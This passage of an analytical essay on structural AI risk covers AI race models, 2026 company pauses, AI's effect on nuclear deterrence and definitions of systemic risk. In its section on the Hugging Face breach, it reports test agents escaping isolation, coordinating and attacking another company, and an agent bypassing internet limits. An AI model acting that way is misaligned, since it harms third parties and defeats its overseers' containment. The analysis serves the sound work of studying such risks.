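These percentages come from invented inputs and are not forecasts, but they illustrate the main results in the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*: more teams and more enmity can increase the danger and, surprisingly, so can more information. In every row, teams that know something about skill are more dangerous than teams that know nothing. But if teams already know their own skill, learning their rivals' skill does not increase the danger in these examples and sometimes reduces it, because a leader that knows its lead is large can be careful and still win. With a wider range of skill, the order can change. For two teams with enmity of 1 and μ of 2, the three figures are 0%, 33% and 42%.

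### What changes when the assumptions change

The model is very simplified. In it, teams race only once, one winner takes everything, and teams cannot make agreements or punish rivals for neglecting safety. Safety precautions in the model always slow a team down, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone.

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which teams repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development until one finishes. Safe development is slower and costs more, but only unsafe teams can suffer a disaster, which wipes out their gains. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a similar game in which teams also share the market in proportion to their speed. For example, an unsafe team that moves 1.5 times as fast as its safe rival gets 60% of the market instead of half. At that speed, and leaving aside the cost of safety and any prize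 for finishing first, a selfish team benefits from cutting corners only if its chance of losing everything is below about 17%.

A private risk of this kind describes a car crash better than human extinction, which would also kill the careful teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) therefore models a hazard that everyone shares. It divides the obstacle to slowing down into three parts: discounting (caring less about later costs and benefits), a hazard externality (harm that falls on others), and the contest itself. A policy that ended the contest would leave the other two parts in place. A company with no rivals could still take too much risk if most of the harm would fall on other people.

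The same paper summarises two more recent models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, which agrees with the 2013 result about extra teams. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that face a shared risk of disaster. The firms race forever only when the risk is low. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

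That last result is compatible with the finding that information is dangerous, because the two models describe different kinds of race. In a single race with no agreements, a team can use information about its rival to work out how much safety it must give up to win. When both firms in a long race would like to slow down, each needs to see that the other has done so. Whether companies should publish what their systems can do therefore depends partly on whether they have any prospect of restraining one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research; if so, a race can destroy the openness and cooperation needed to end it.

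In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the assumption that each side gains by racing whatever the other does, which would make the race a Prisoner's Dilemma. They argue that advocates of racing overestimate its benefits and overlook how much it encourages opponents to race. In the earlier example of two states on the brink of war, suppose the danger of racing cuts the score for striking alone from 4 to 2, below the 3 that each side gets from mutual restraint. Each side then does best by holding back if the other does, but will still race if it expects the other to. Inspections and communication can help more here than in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

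*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choose unsafe development because the risk is low, because they like risk, or because of their position in the race. The experiment varied the maximum private risk across three treatments. It reports that falling behind drove unsafe choices. This fits both Uber's position in 2018 and the 2013 model, in which teams that know they are weak choose less safety. But people playing an idealised game do not have to fear killing anyone, so the experiment may exaggerate how readily real developers would cut corners.

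### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also make products safer, but a model that assumes every precaution slows development excludes this possibility. A commenter on a LessWrong page, *ai arms race*, objected that teams may have to make their systems safe in at least some respects before they are effective in the real world. For example, a company cannot sell many rides in a self-driving car that hits people, or many subscriptions to an AI assistant that deletes its customers' files.

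The Uber crash partly supports the objection. The company stopped testing on public roads for nine months and closed its Tempe operation while its rivals carried on, so dangerous testing was a poor way to catch up. Pennsylvania's experience after the crash is also encouraging. The state introduced a voluntary permit for testing automated vehicles, and all six developers testing there applied. Officials told the NTSB that the permit was itself an incentive because it served as the state's stamp of approval. None of the six received it without first sending more documents or explanations.

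In Pennsylvania, however, a public agency had set the standard and checked the applications. Passengers can tell whether a ride is smooth but not whether the software will recognise someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road, so companies have more reason to compete on smoothness unless somebody makes safety visible too.

Competition also improves safety because companies and customers respond to failures, but they can do this only if they survive them. Uber could change its cars after one death. A laboratory whose first serious failure caused an existential catastrophe could not improve, and its customers could not switch to a safer rival. The argument that competition improves safety therefore applies well to frequent, visible harms that fall on the company responsible, but it is much weaker for the rare, shared catastrophes that most worry people who write about existential risk.

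### Promises and pauses in 2026

The actions of leading AI companies in 2026 provided evidence for both sides of this argument. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy for handling dangerous capabilities as its models improve. The company comprehensively rewrote the policy on 24 February, according to its own page, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

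Anthropic wrote its rivals' progress into its own rules, which is unusually direct evidence that competition affects decisions about safety. The new condition resembles the 2013 result for public information, in which the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Anthropic could defend the condition by arguing that one company's pause barely lowers total risk if several others continue. But a company in a close race also has a commercial reason to find that argument convincing.

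Six months later, both Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, slowed some of their work without waiting for anyone else. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company delayed its largest planned run of this kind of training, which rewards a system for success, until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

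OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause most other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). It also dropped a release planned for October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

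These decisions refute the claim that no company in a race can stop, but they do not show that a company could stop for long. The August pauses lasted only weeks, covered only part of the companies' work and followed embarrassing security failures. By then each company had its own reasons to be careful, such as its reputation and the attention of regulators, so the private-risk models would also predict some restraint. A harder test would be a year-long pause by a company that had suffered no incident, while its rivals kept releasing better models.

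The companies' leaders seem to agree that some forms of restraint require others to join in. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to only the first on its own. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI (2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Anthropic's promise therefore raised its rival's stated standard, though outside evaluation slows a company much less than a long pause would.

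### The Hugging Face breach

Most of the summer's pauses followed security incidents, and the best known incident is a useful test of the definitions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The following month, OpenAI published its own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also investigated. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

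People who see the breach as an accident will focus on containment. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack another company, and the isolation that should have held them failed. That failure explains how the attack was possible and suggests an obvious remedy, but it does not explain why the agents attacked once they could.

Misalignment explains that part better. METR thought that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked, so they were pursuing something related to their task by means OpenAI had not authorised. This would be misalignment under the definition used by Shah and colleagues at DeepMind if the agents knew, in the paper's broad sense of the word, that OpenAI did not intend this. Better isolation would have stopped this attack without changing what the agents were trying to do.

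A structural reading would have to explain why a capable company tested such agents with containment that failed. Although hundreds of agents acted together, they all belonged to OpenAI, which could have prevented the attack by itself. The breach therefore fails the single-actor counterfactual and is not structural in the sense that matters here. A definition based on incentives could still include it, but only if a deadline or a rival's progress had led OpenAI to accept weaker containment.

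The evidence of such pressure is circumstantial. The race between OpenAI and Anthropic was close, and both companies' leaders said that the industry needed to control its pace. Anthropic had similar failures in the same period, when its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as the Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Two rivals making similar mistakes within a few months suggests a common cause, and haste is a plausible one. But perhaps neither company knew how to contain agents this capable, in which case they could have made the same mistakes without competition.

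Based on what METR and the companies have reported, accident and misalignment together therefore explain the breach better than competition does. To show that competition mattered, an investigator would need a record of who weakened or skipped a precaution and what they hoped to gain, as exists for Uber's decision to remove the second operator.

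## How AI systems that are not agents could weaken nuclear deterrence

Competition affects how companies build AI. The other half of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme is how AI affects people who have no part in building it. Their leading example was nuclear deterrence, in which a state dissuades an enemy from attacking by threatening to retaliate. A president in a nuclear crisis may never consult an AI system, but AI may have changed what a rival can do and what the president fears.

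### Systems that only supply information

An agentic AI system pursues a goal through its own actions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A non-agentic system classifies, predicts or analyses for people and leaves any action to them. For example, a program that only marks likely missile launchers on satellite photographs is non-agentic. Engineers could blur the line by building the program into a drone that follows the launchers it finds, but the argument about deterrence applies even if the program only marks photographs.

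The idea is older than today's AI. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Geist and Lohn (2018) described a US research project from the late 1980s, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, that tried to make Soviet mobile missiles easier to target. Its programs would have turned reconnaissance data into targeting plans for B-2 bomber crews, without controlling any weapon. In a magazine article the same year, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, Lohn and Geist (2018) wrote that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never directly controlled nuclear weapons.

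The usual remedies for misalignment therefore do not reduce this risk, because a program that finds missile launchers as its makers intend would alarm a rival more than one that often mistakes lorries for them.

### The argument and its first premise

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Deterrence between nuclear-armed states depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack.
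2. AI-assisted sensing and data analysis could help a state to find its rival's submarines, mobile missiles and command posts.
3. A state that fears for these forces has a reason to strike or escalate early in a crisis.
4. Nuclear war therefore becomes more likely, even if no AI system takes part in it.

None of the premises involves an AI system with goals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that "it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario really is".

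The first and least controversial premise is that during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, so neither could gain by attacking. Specialists call this strategic stability. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) defines it narrowly as the lack of any incentive to attempt a disarming first strike, and more broadly as the lack of military conflict between nuclear-armed states. The argument depends only on the narrow definition. Geist and Lohn add that AI could weaken stability without making a nuclear war winnable, just by casting doubt on whether a state would retaliate at some level of conflict.

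Their study came out of three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants from nuclear security, AI research, government and industry. The participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could severely weaken strategic stability by 2040, but not on how or why. Geist and Lohn suspected that the AI researchers who took part cared more about safety than most in their field, so the workshops may have included too few people who expect AI to change nothing.

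### When striking first looks better

A simple model shows why the second premise matters for the third. Suppose a state loses F if it strikes first, S if its rival strikes first, and nothing if neither strikes. If it puts the chance of an imminent attack at p, then waiting costs it pS on average, while striking costs it F. Striking looks better when pS is greater than F, or in other words when

p > F/S.

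If the rival's forces are secure, the rival can retaliate with almost everything it has. A state might then lose 95 by striking first and 100 by striking second, so it would have to be more than 95% sure of an attack before striking first looked better. If a first strike would disarm the rival, the state might lose only 40 by striking first, and the threshold would fall to 40%. This change can happen because one government has learned where the other keeps its weapons, even if neither has become more aggressive or less competent.

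If each state can disarm the other, each one's fear also increases the other's. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival wants a war. That is well below 40%, so the government would wait. But it also thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival that doesn't want war would strike out of fear. The total chance of an attack is 20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%, or 44%. That is above 40%, so the government strikes, as its rival feared it might. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes others less safe, and they respond in ways that endanger the first.

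If only one state can find the other's weapons, the stronger state's threshold falls to 40%, but the weaker state's stays near 95% because it would still face almost full retaliation if it struck first. The weaker state gains little by starting an all-out war with an enemy whose own forces are safe, so the common phrase "use it or lose it" is too simple. But it does have reasons to take smaller risks, such as dispersing its missiles, letting field commanders launch them, or firing a few in the hope of frightening the enemy into stopping. The stronger state, whose threshold is low, may mistake any of these steps for the start of an attack.

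Fear is not the only possible motive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large a prize would tempt a state to strike. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the rival's arsenal, D the cost of a nuclear war if it fails, and I a cost that the attacker bears either way. The prize must be worth at least

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If D is 100 and I is negligible, a strike with a 10% chance of success needs a prize worth 900 to break even. The break-even prize falls to 100 at a 50% chance and about 11 at 90%. Better targeting therefore makes a first strike more tempting, as well as making waiting more frightening.

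Both models leave out most of what governments do in a crisis, such as calling each other. They also matter only when an attack seems fairly likely. On an ordinary day, a government might put the chance of an imminent attack at far less than 1% and would wait under either threshold. The lower threshold becomes dangerous in a severe crisis or after a false alarm. Geist and Lohn give the example of 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system malfunctioned and falsely reported an American attack.

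### Striking silos and mobile missiles

Missile silos do not move, so AI is hardly needed to find them. Accurate missiles made them vulnerable long ago. If one warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a silo, two independent warheads have a 96% chance. Geist and Lohn mention that AI might also help precise conventional weapons destroy silos, but they did not estimate how likely this is. Such a capability would be especially destabilising, because a threat to use conventional weapons is easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war.

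The United States, Russia and China responded to the weakness of silos by putting weapons on submarines, and Russia and China also rely heavily on missiles that move by road or rail. An attacker who finds a mobile launcher may still miss it, because the launcher can drive away while the attacker's weapon is in flight. At 30 kilometres an hour, a launcher could be anywhere within 5 kilometres of its last known position after ten minutes, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After three minutes, the area is about 7 square kilometres.

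RAND had modeled this problem by combining limits on sensors and image processing with the speed and destructive radius of different weapons. In the model, covering one launcher took three 475-kiloton W88 warheads with a flight time of ten minutes, or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads. One or two nuclear cruise missile warheads could cover it if the attacker launched from close by. With a flight time of a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be enough.

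*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and national security, is more alarming. It suggests that AI might be able to pinpoint all of a state's mobile launchers. But on RAND's figures, an attacker that had located 100 launchers at once would still need 300 W88 warheads, and would have to track every launcher until it fired them. Destroying ten launchers would take only 30 warheads, so states with small arsenals are more at risk. According to Geist and Lohn, the United States was interested in tracking the mobile missiles of a minor nuclear power, and Russia and China worried that the same technology would eventually threaten theirs.

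RAND's model therefore supports a weaker form of the second premise. AI could remove one obstacle to a disarming strike, but the attacker would also need weapons close to the launchers. Moving them there would be easy to notice and would cause alarm. The attacker's opportunities might last only minutes, which would add pressure on both sides. Geist and Lohn saw some hope in the need for nearby weapons, because states could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance away and check that others had done so.

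### Finding submarines

Submarines matter most to the argument because a state that loses its silos and mobile missiles can still retaliate from the sea. Some analysts expect that submarines will no longer be able to hide. *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 Australian study from the ANU National Security College, says in its full title that the task of avoiding detection may be "insuperable". The study looked about 30 years ahead, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020). Asia Times reports that David Stupples, a British professor of electronic engineering, thinks the oceans could become transparent by the mid-2030s.

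In August 2025, engineers at a Chinese helicopter institute reported that an AI system for hunting submarines could reduce a submarine's chance of escape to 5%, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI could cut submarines' survival chance to 5%*. The system combines data from sonar buoys, other underwater sound sensors and radar with the water's temperature and salt content, according to heise online's *Only 5 percent chance of escape*. Asia Times reports that two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, objected that such a result would need several connected layers of sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on how the target sounds. DW reported that Western military experts doubted the system was an immediate threat.

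Even a 5% chance of each submarine escaping might be enough to deter an attacker. If ten submarines are at sea and each has an independent 5% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 40%. A single Chinese Jin-class submarine can carry up to 12 missiles, so any that escaped could retaliate against the attacker's cities.

The most detailed case for thinking that submarines will stay hidden is Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*. He begins with an idealised hunt in which the searcher always detects a submarine within a certain range and never has a false alarm. If the submarine stayed still, one complete sweep of the area would find it. But a moving submarine can slip into water that the searcher has already covered. In the standard formula for random search, the chance of finding it is

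1 − e^(−t/T),

where t is the time spent searching and T is the time that one complete sweep takes. After one sweep's worth of searching the chance is 63%. Reaching 95% takes three times as long as a sweep, and reaching 99% takes more than four times as long. If a sweep takes ten days, a searcher that wants to be 99% sure needs about 46.

Real searchers also have to deal with noise. A sensor network may have to decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine. If it makes a million decisions an hour and one in 100,000 is a false alarm, it will report 240 submarines a day that aren't there. Making the detector less sensitive reduces the false alarms but misses more real submarines. The false reports can also form tracks that look just like a real submarine's. Once false alarms are dense enough, a tracking program can fail completely even with unlimited computing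 power.

This limit matters for AI because better analysis cannot recover a signal that the sensors never separated from the noise. Sanchez (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, which examines quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. The only real improvement he found came from applying AI to passive sonar, which listens for a submarine without sending out sound, and he calls that gain evolutionary. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick expects these submarines to be reliable for 20 years or more.

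Other evidence also suggests that submarines remain hard to detect. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because each was too quiet for the other to hear. Rising sea temperatures are changing how sound travels, and *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that the range at which sonar can detect a submarine is shrinking in most of the areas it modelled. A witness told the UK Parliament that NASA had once made the water transparent by layering several sensors, but only over a fairly small area about 25 miles off the coast, and that nobody could do the same for a whole ocean.

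Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to find than American ones. Both countries keep many of theirs in protected waters near home, known as bastions, where ships, aircraft and seabed sensors can threaten anyone hunting them. Stefanick treats this as two simultaneous searches, with the hunter looking for the submarine and the defender looking for the hunter. If the defender is three times as likely to detect the hunter in any given hour as the hunter is to detect the submarine, the defender has a 75% chance of making the first detection. A submarine whose crew suspects it is being followed can also lead its pursuer past the defender's sensors.

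Stefanick and Sanchez have the better case for the next two decades, because they explain why submarines are hard to detect at sea, while those who expect the oceans to become transparent mostly extrapolate from better sensors. But navies keep their best sonar data secret, so outsiders might miss an important advance. These forecasts also assume that research will continue at roughly its usual pace. If AI greatly accelerated science, it might find a new detectable trace that submarines leave, although the sea would still be noisy.

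### Whether countermeasures are cheap

Even if AI exposes a state's hidden forces, the state can respond. Participants in RAND's first workshop suggested that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counter. An AI expert in the second argued that states could feed misleading images to the programs that looked for their launchers, since most machine-learning systems can be fooled this way. Officials in the third preferred to attack the sensors and communications that the programs depended on. Decoys and jamming can also counter detection at sea, where Stefanick expects new technology to protect submarines sooner and more cheaply than it threatens them. Sensors are easier to install and maintain near one's own coast than near an enemy's.

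*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the main reason for doubt, which is that nuclear forces take a long time to change. The US Navy formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads usually take a decade. If AI allowed a rival to find a new method of attack every few years, programmes this slow could not keep up.

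This reply is strong against the idea that a state could redesign its submarines in time, but much weaker against decoys, jamming and changes of patrol route. The attacker also needs equipment that is slow to build. A government can update its software overnight, but the software needs data from satellites, seabed cables and patrol aircraft. China is building such a network. Erickson (2026), in a statement to a US congressional commission, lists seabed sensors, underwater drones, surveillance ships and patrol aircraft, though he says that China's main undersea concern is still attacking surface ships. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to the same commission, Horowitz (2026) calls China's programme arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War. Such a large build-up gives rivals years to notice and respond.

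Countermeasures such as decoys let a state wait in a crisis only if it trusts them, and it cannot test them against an enemy's secret tracking system. Deception can also make a first strike more attractive. Geist and Lohn point out that a state might feel safe attacking if it thought it could fool its rival's warning system.

### Warning time and machine advice

AI might also calm a crisis by giving leaders better information. More reliable early warning could prevent a repeat of the 1983 false alarm, and better intelligence would make it harder to prepare an attack in secret. Geist and Lohn describe a virtuous circle in which a state that understands its rivals better can reassure its allies with fewer weapons, which alarms its rivals less. In the most optimistic version, rivals would share the program they used for advice on escalation, so that each knew what the other would tolerate.

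However, better warning does not always make a state safer. Suppose the rival is preparing to attack in one crisis out of 1,000, and a warning system detects 99% of those preparations. The table shows what happens as false alarms become rarer.

| False alarms when no attack is coming | Chance that an alarm is real | State with a 40% threshold | State with a 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% | Waits | Waits |
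| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | Strikes | Waits |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | Strikes | Waits |

Nobody in this example acts on the worst system, because almost all its alarms are false. The middle system is good enough for a frightened government to act on, although half its alarms are still false. With the best system, mistaken strikes are a tenth as common as with the middle one. Participants in the RAND workshops expected the same pattern, with the greatest danger just after AI first makes something possible. In every row, the state with the higher threshold waits, so both sides need secure forces even when warning is accurate.

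Geist and Lohn set three conditions for the virtuous circle. Every state would need similar access to the technology, the rivals' intentions would have to be peaceful, and officials' confidence in the system would have to be justified. The first condition looks especially hard to meet. If only one state could see clearly, the other would probably feel more exposed and trust its rival less. Stupples has the same doubt about submarines, writing in *AI, drone ships and new sensors could leave submarines with few places to hide* that a transparent ocean might discourage surprise attacks or start a new race to preserve secrecy.

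Leaders may also have less time to use what they learn. Hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones shorten the warning of an attack. According to *Out of the Loop Again*, some American strategists have suggested that the United States may need an automated response as a result. Few scholars want to automate the decision to launch, but a machine that only gives advice can still mislead its users. The Soviet Union built a program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike, which is the quantity p in the model above. If such a program overestimated p, it could lead its users to start a war.

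Nuclear war is a particular problem for AI advisers because nobody has data on one, although simulations and exercises can fill part of the gap and human advisers lack the data too. Enemies also have strong reasons to deceive such a system by hacking it, tampering with its training data or moving their forces in patterns that it misreads. Geist and Lohn thought that success at war games could persuade commanders to trust an AI adviser at least as much as a human one. Younger participants in the workshops seemed more comfortable with this than older ones.

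### Whether fear is enough

Defenders of the argument answer this evidence about submarines and launchers by pointing to how rivals perceive a tracking system. Geist and Lohn write that such a system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that one that almost works might be more dangerous than one that does. A rival cannot inspect the system, so it has to plan for the worst. According to *Against racing to AGI*, nuclear powers would then be likely to move towards hair-trigger alert and take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

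There is some evidence that governments react when their nuclear deterrent seems vulnerable. Around 2000, Russia planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones. It later returned to large silo-based missiles with the Sarmat, although it could hardly expect these to survive a first strike unless it launched them during the attack. Geist and Lohn attribute the change to fears that the mobile missiles were vulnerable, and AI was only one source of those fears. Late in the Cold War, Soviet leaders worried that a first strike might kill them before they could respond. They reportedly considered a system that would retaliate automatically, but chose one that passed the decision to human commanders.

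In these cases, fear led Moscow to prepare for faster retaliation instead of striking first. Such preparations can still cause an accidental war, but the path is less direct and less certain than in the simple model. A frightened state may also build more weapons, which would be expensive and alarm its rivals but would make its forces harder to destroy.

The Cold War also provides a partial test of the third premise. American submarines could often follow Soviet missile submarines from port throughout their patrols. Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, later said that he felt "very comfortable" about being able to do serious damage to that force at short notice. No war followed, but the Soviet Union still had missiles on land and may not have known how exposed its submarines were, so the case doesn't refute the premise. It does suggest that one part of an arsenal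 can be vulnerable without disaster following, and that leaders' beliefs about vulnerability matter more than the vulnerability itself.

Relying on perception also weakens the argument, because accurate public analysis could reduce fear that does not depend on what AI can really do. People in the West immediately doubted the Chinese claim about a 5% chance of escape, so governments do not have to believe every alarming headline. But they may find it harder to dismiss a secret programme than a published one, and RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* points out that the United States and China have no formal arms control agreement. Without one, each has fewer ways to show the other that its fears are exaggerated.

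AI probably won't allow one large nuclear power to disarm another in the next two decades, but it could make leaders less certain that their weapons would survive an attack and more likely to believe a warning of one. The danger is greater for states with few weapons or no submarines. None of the studies cited here estimates how much this danger adds to the annual chance of nuclear war.

### Defence that looks like attack in cyberspace

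Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other example from international security was the cybersecurity dilemma, scholars' term for the security dilemma that states face in their computer networks.

A good defender wants to know what its enemies are planning and which tools they will use, and one way to find out is to break into their networks. Gaining access to a well-protected system can take months, so the defender has to begin long before any crisis. But someone who can read files on a network can often also delete them or shut the network down. A government that discovers an intruder in its power grid or missile command therefore cannot tell whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare an attack. It may respond by breaking into the intruder's networks, perhaps also for purely defensive reasons.

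An AI system that lists software flaws for human experts is enough to weaken nuclear deterrence, even if it cannot act by itself. The Federation of American Scientists observes that a tool that helps defenders find weaknesses can also help attackers exploit them faster. If intrusion becomes easier, states will discover more intruders and have more occasions to assume that an intruder is preparing an attack. The victim may also repair the flaw at any time, so a state that expects to lose its access soon has a reason to use it before then.

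The two dilemmas can combine. Suppose a state breaks into its rival's nuclear command system only to get early warning of an attack. If the rival finds the intruder during a crisis, it may fear that it is about to lose control of its missiles, and that fear could lead it to attack.

AI can also help defenders, who can use the same tools to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Defenders can also change their own software, which an intruder usually cannot do openly. The balance between attack and defence will probably differ between a company that installs updates within hours and an armed force that still runs decades-old equipment.

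### Whether to call it AI risk

Suppose a nuclear war began because one state feared that its rival had found its submarines. Humans would have given the orders, and the missiles might contain no AI. One could reasonably object that this is nuclear risk, and that satellites, accurate missiles and suspicion contributed as much as AI. If AI's contribution were enough to make it AI risk, one could also speak of satellite risk or sonar risk, and almost any modern war would count as an AI catastrophe if an analyst had used a computer program.

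Zwetsloot and Dafoe are more careful, claiming only that AI would have "elevated the risk of nuclear war", which can be true however the war is labelled. Clarke and Whittlestone's phrase, "non-AI risks partly caused by AI", is clumsy but accurate for the same reason.

The distinction affects estimates of the total risk from AI. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year without AI and 1.1% with it, AI would be responsible for the extra 0.1 percentage points. Counting the whole 1.1% as AI risk would overstate AI's contribution elevenfold. Analysts who classify risks by their immediate cause would make the opposite mistake and count none of it, because a human ordered the launch.

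Whether this danger counts as structural may depend on the definition. It fits the incentive-based definition well, since both governments may be competent and want peace. It may fail the single-actor counterfactual, because a state that alone had the tracking system could remove most of the added risk by giving it up. If several rivals had such systems, one state giving up its own would help much less.

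The practical question is whether changing something about AI would lower the risk. A laboratory could refuse to help with targeting, and a government could decide not to look for certain submarines. But participants in RAND's second workshop doubted that states could control military AI as they control nuclear materials, since software is much easier to copy and hide. They thought the sensor platforms that such AI needs would be easier to monitor. Much of the work of reducing the risk may therefore fall to arms control negotiators, who can count aircraft and agree on where they may fly without examining the software on board.

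## How systemic, accumulative and gradual risks relate to structural risk

Writers on AI often use "systemic", "accumulative", "multi-agent" or "gradual" risk where others would write "structural" risk. The terms overlap, but each sorts risks by a different feature. For example, a nuclear war that began because one state had found another's submarines would have structural causes. But it would not be gradual, since it might be over in a day, and it would not require AI systems to interact with each other.

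### Two meanings of systemic risk

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that one failure will spread, as when a bank's collapse brings down the banks that lent to it. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, uses the term more loosely for broad harms to society from the widespread use of general-purpose AI, which it treats as a third category of risk alongside malicious use and malfunctions. The 2025 edition listed market concentration, environmental damage and loss of privacy as systemic risks, while the 2026 edition concentrates on jobs and human autonomy. Such harms can occur even if every system works properly and nobody misuses one, so this meaning is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structural risk.

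The European Union's AI Act gives "systemic risk" a narrower legal meaning. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread widely through the products that companies build on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition does not depend on incentives or fault.

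The EU's 2025 code of practice, which helps companies comply with the Act, specifies four systemic risks, none of which is structural by most definitions. Three are attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and harmful manipulation. These are mostly misuse, because typically someone wants the harm and the model helps them cause it. The fourth, loss of control over the model, is mostly misalignment. Companies must also look for further systemic risks, which could include structural ones.

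This choice makes sense for a law aimed at the companies that make models, because a company can test whether its model helps people design a pathogen but can hardly test whether the model will put a tenth of the workforce out of a job. The shared name is still misleading, because European law requires companies to manage "systemic risk" without necessarily requiring anyone to manage the harms that the International AI Safety Report lists under that term.

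### Accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a sudden large-scale event kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects, as when a superintelligent system seizes resources to pursue its own goal. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

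A decisive catastrophe starts with one system that has access to almost everything, so its effects spread everywhere and nothing counteracts them. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many systems, each of which disturbs only part of society. Their effects then combine and reinforce one another, and society gradually becomes less able to correct itself.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER". The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and hackers have turned household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots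 break out, and faulty AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario mixes causes that most definitions of structural risk would separate. Companies automate quickly for commercial reasons, which is a structural cause. The people who attack the power grids and the bioterrorists earlier in the story act with malice. Kasirzadeh sorts risks by their path to harm, so the actors' motives don't affect her classification.

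She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic shows only that harm can spread, not that it would be permanent, and most economies recovered within a few years.

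Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to monitor them, through a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators do. Decisive risks, in contrast, would need central control of advanced AI development. Monitoring them this way is sensible, but the monitors would need to know which signs to look for, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers have not yet identified the signals that a society is nearing collapse.

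### Multi-agent risk

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report led by Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes three ways that interactions between many AI systems can go wrong. In miscoordination, the systems have compatible goals but fail to act together. In conflict, their goals clash. In collusion, they cooperate when people want them to compete, as when two shops' pricing programs learn to keep prices high.

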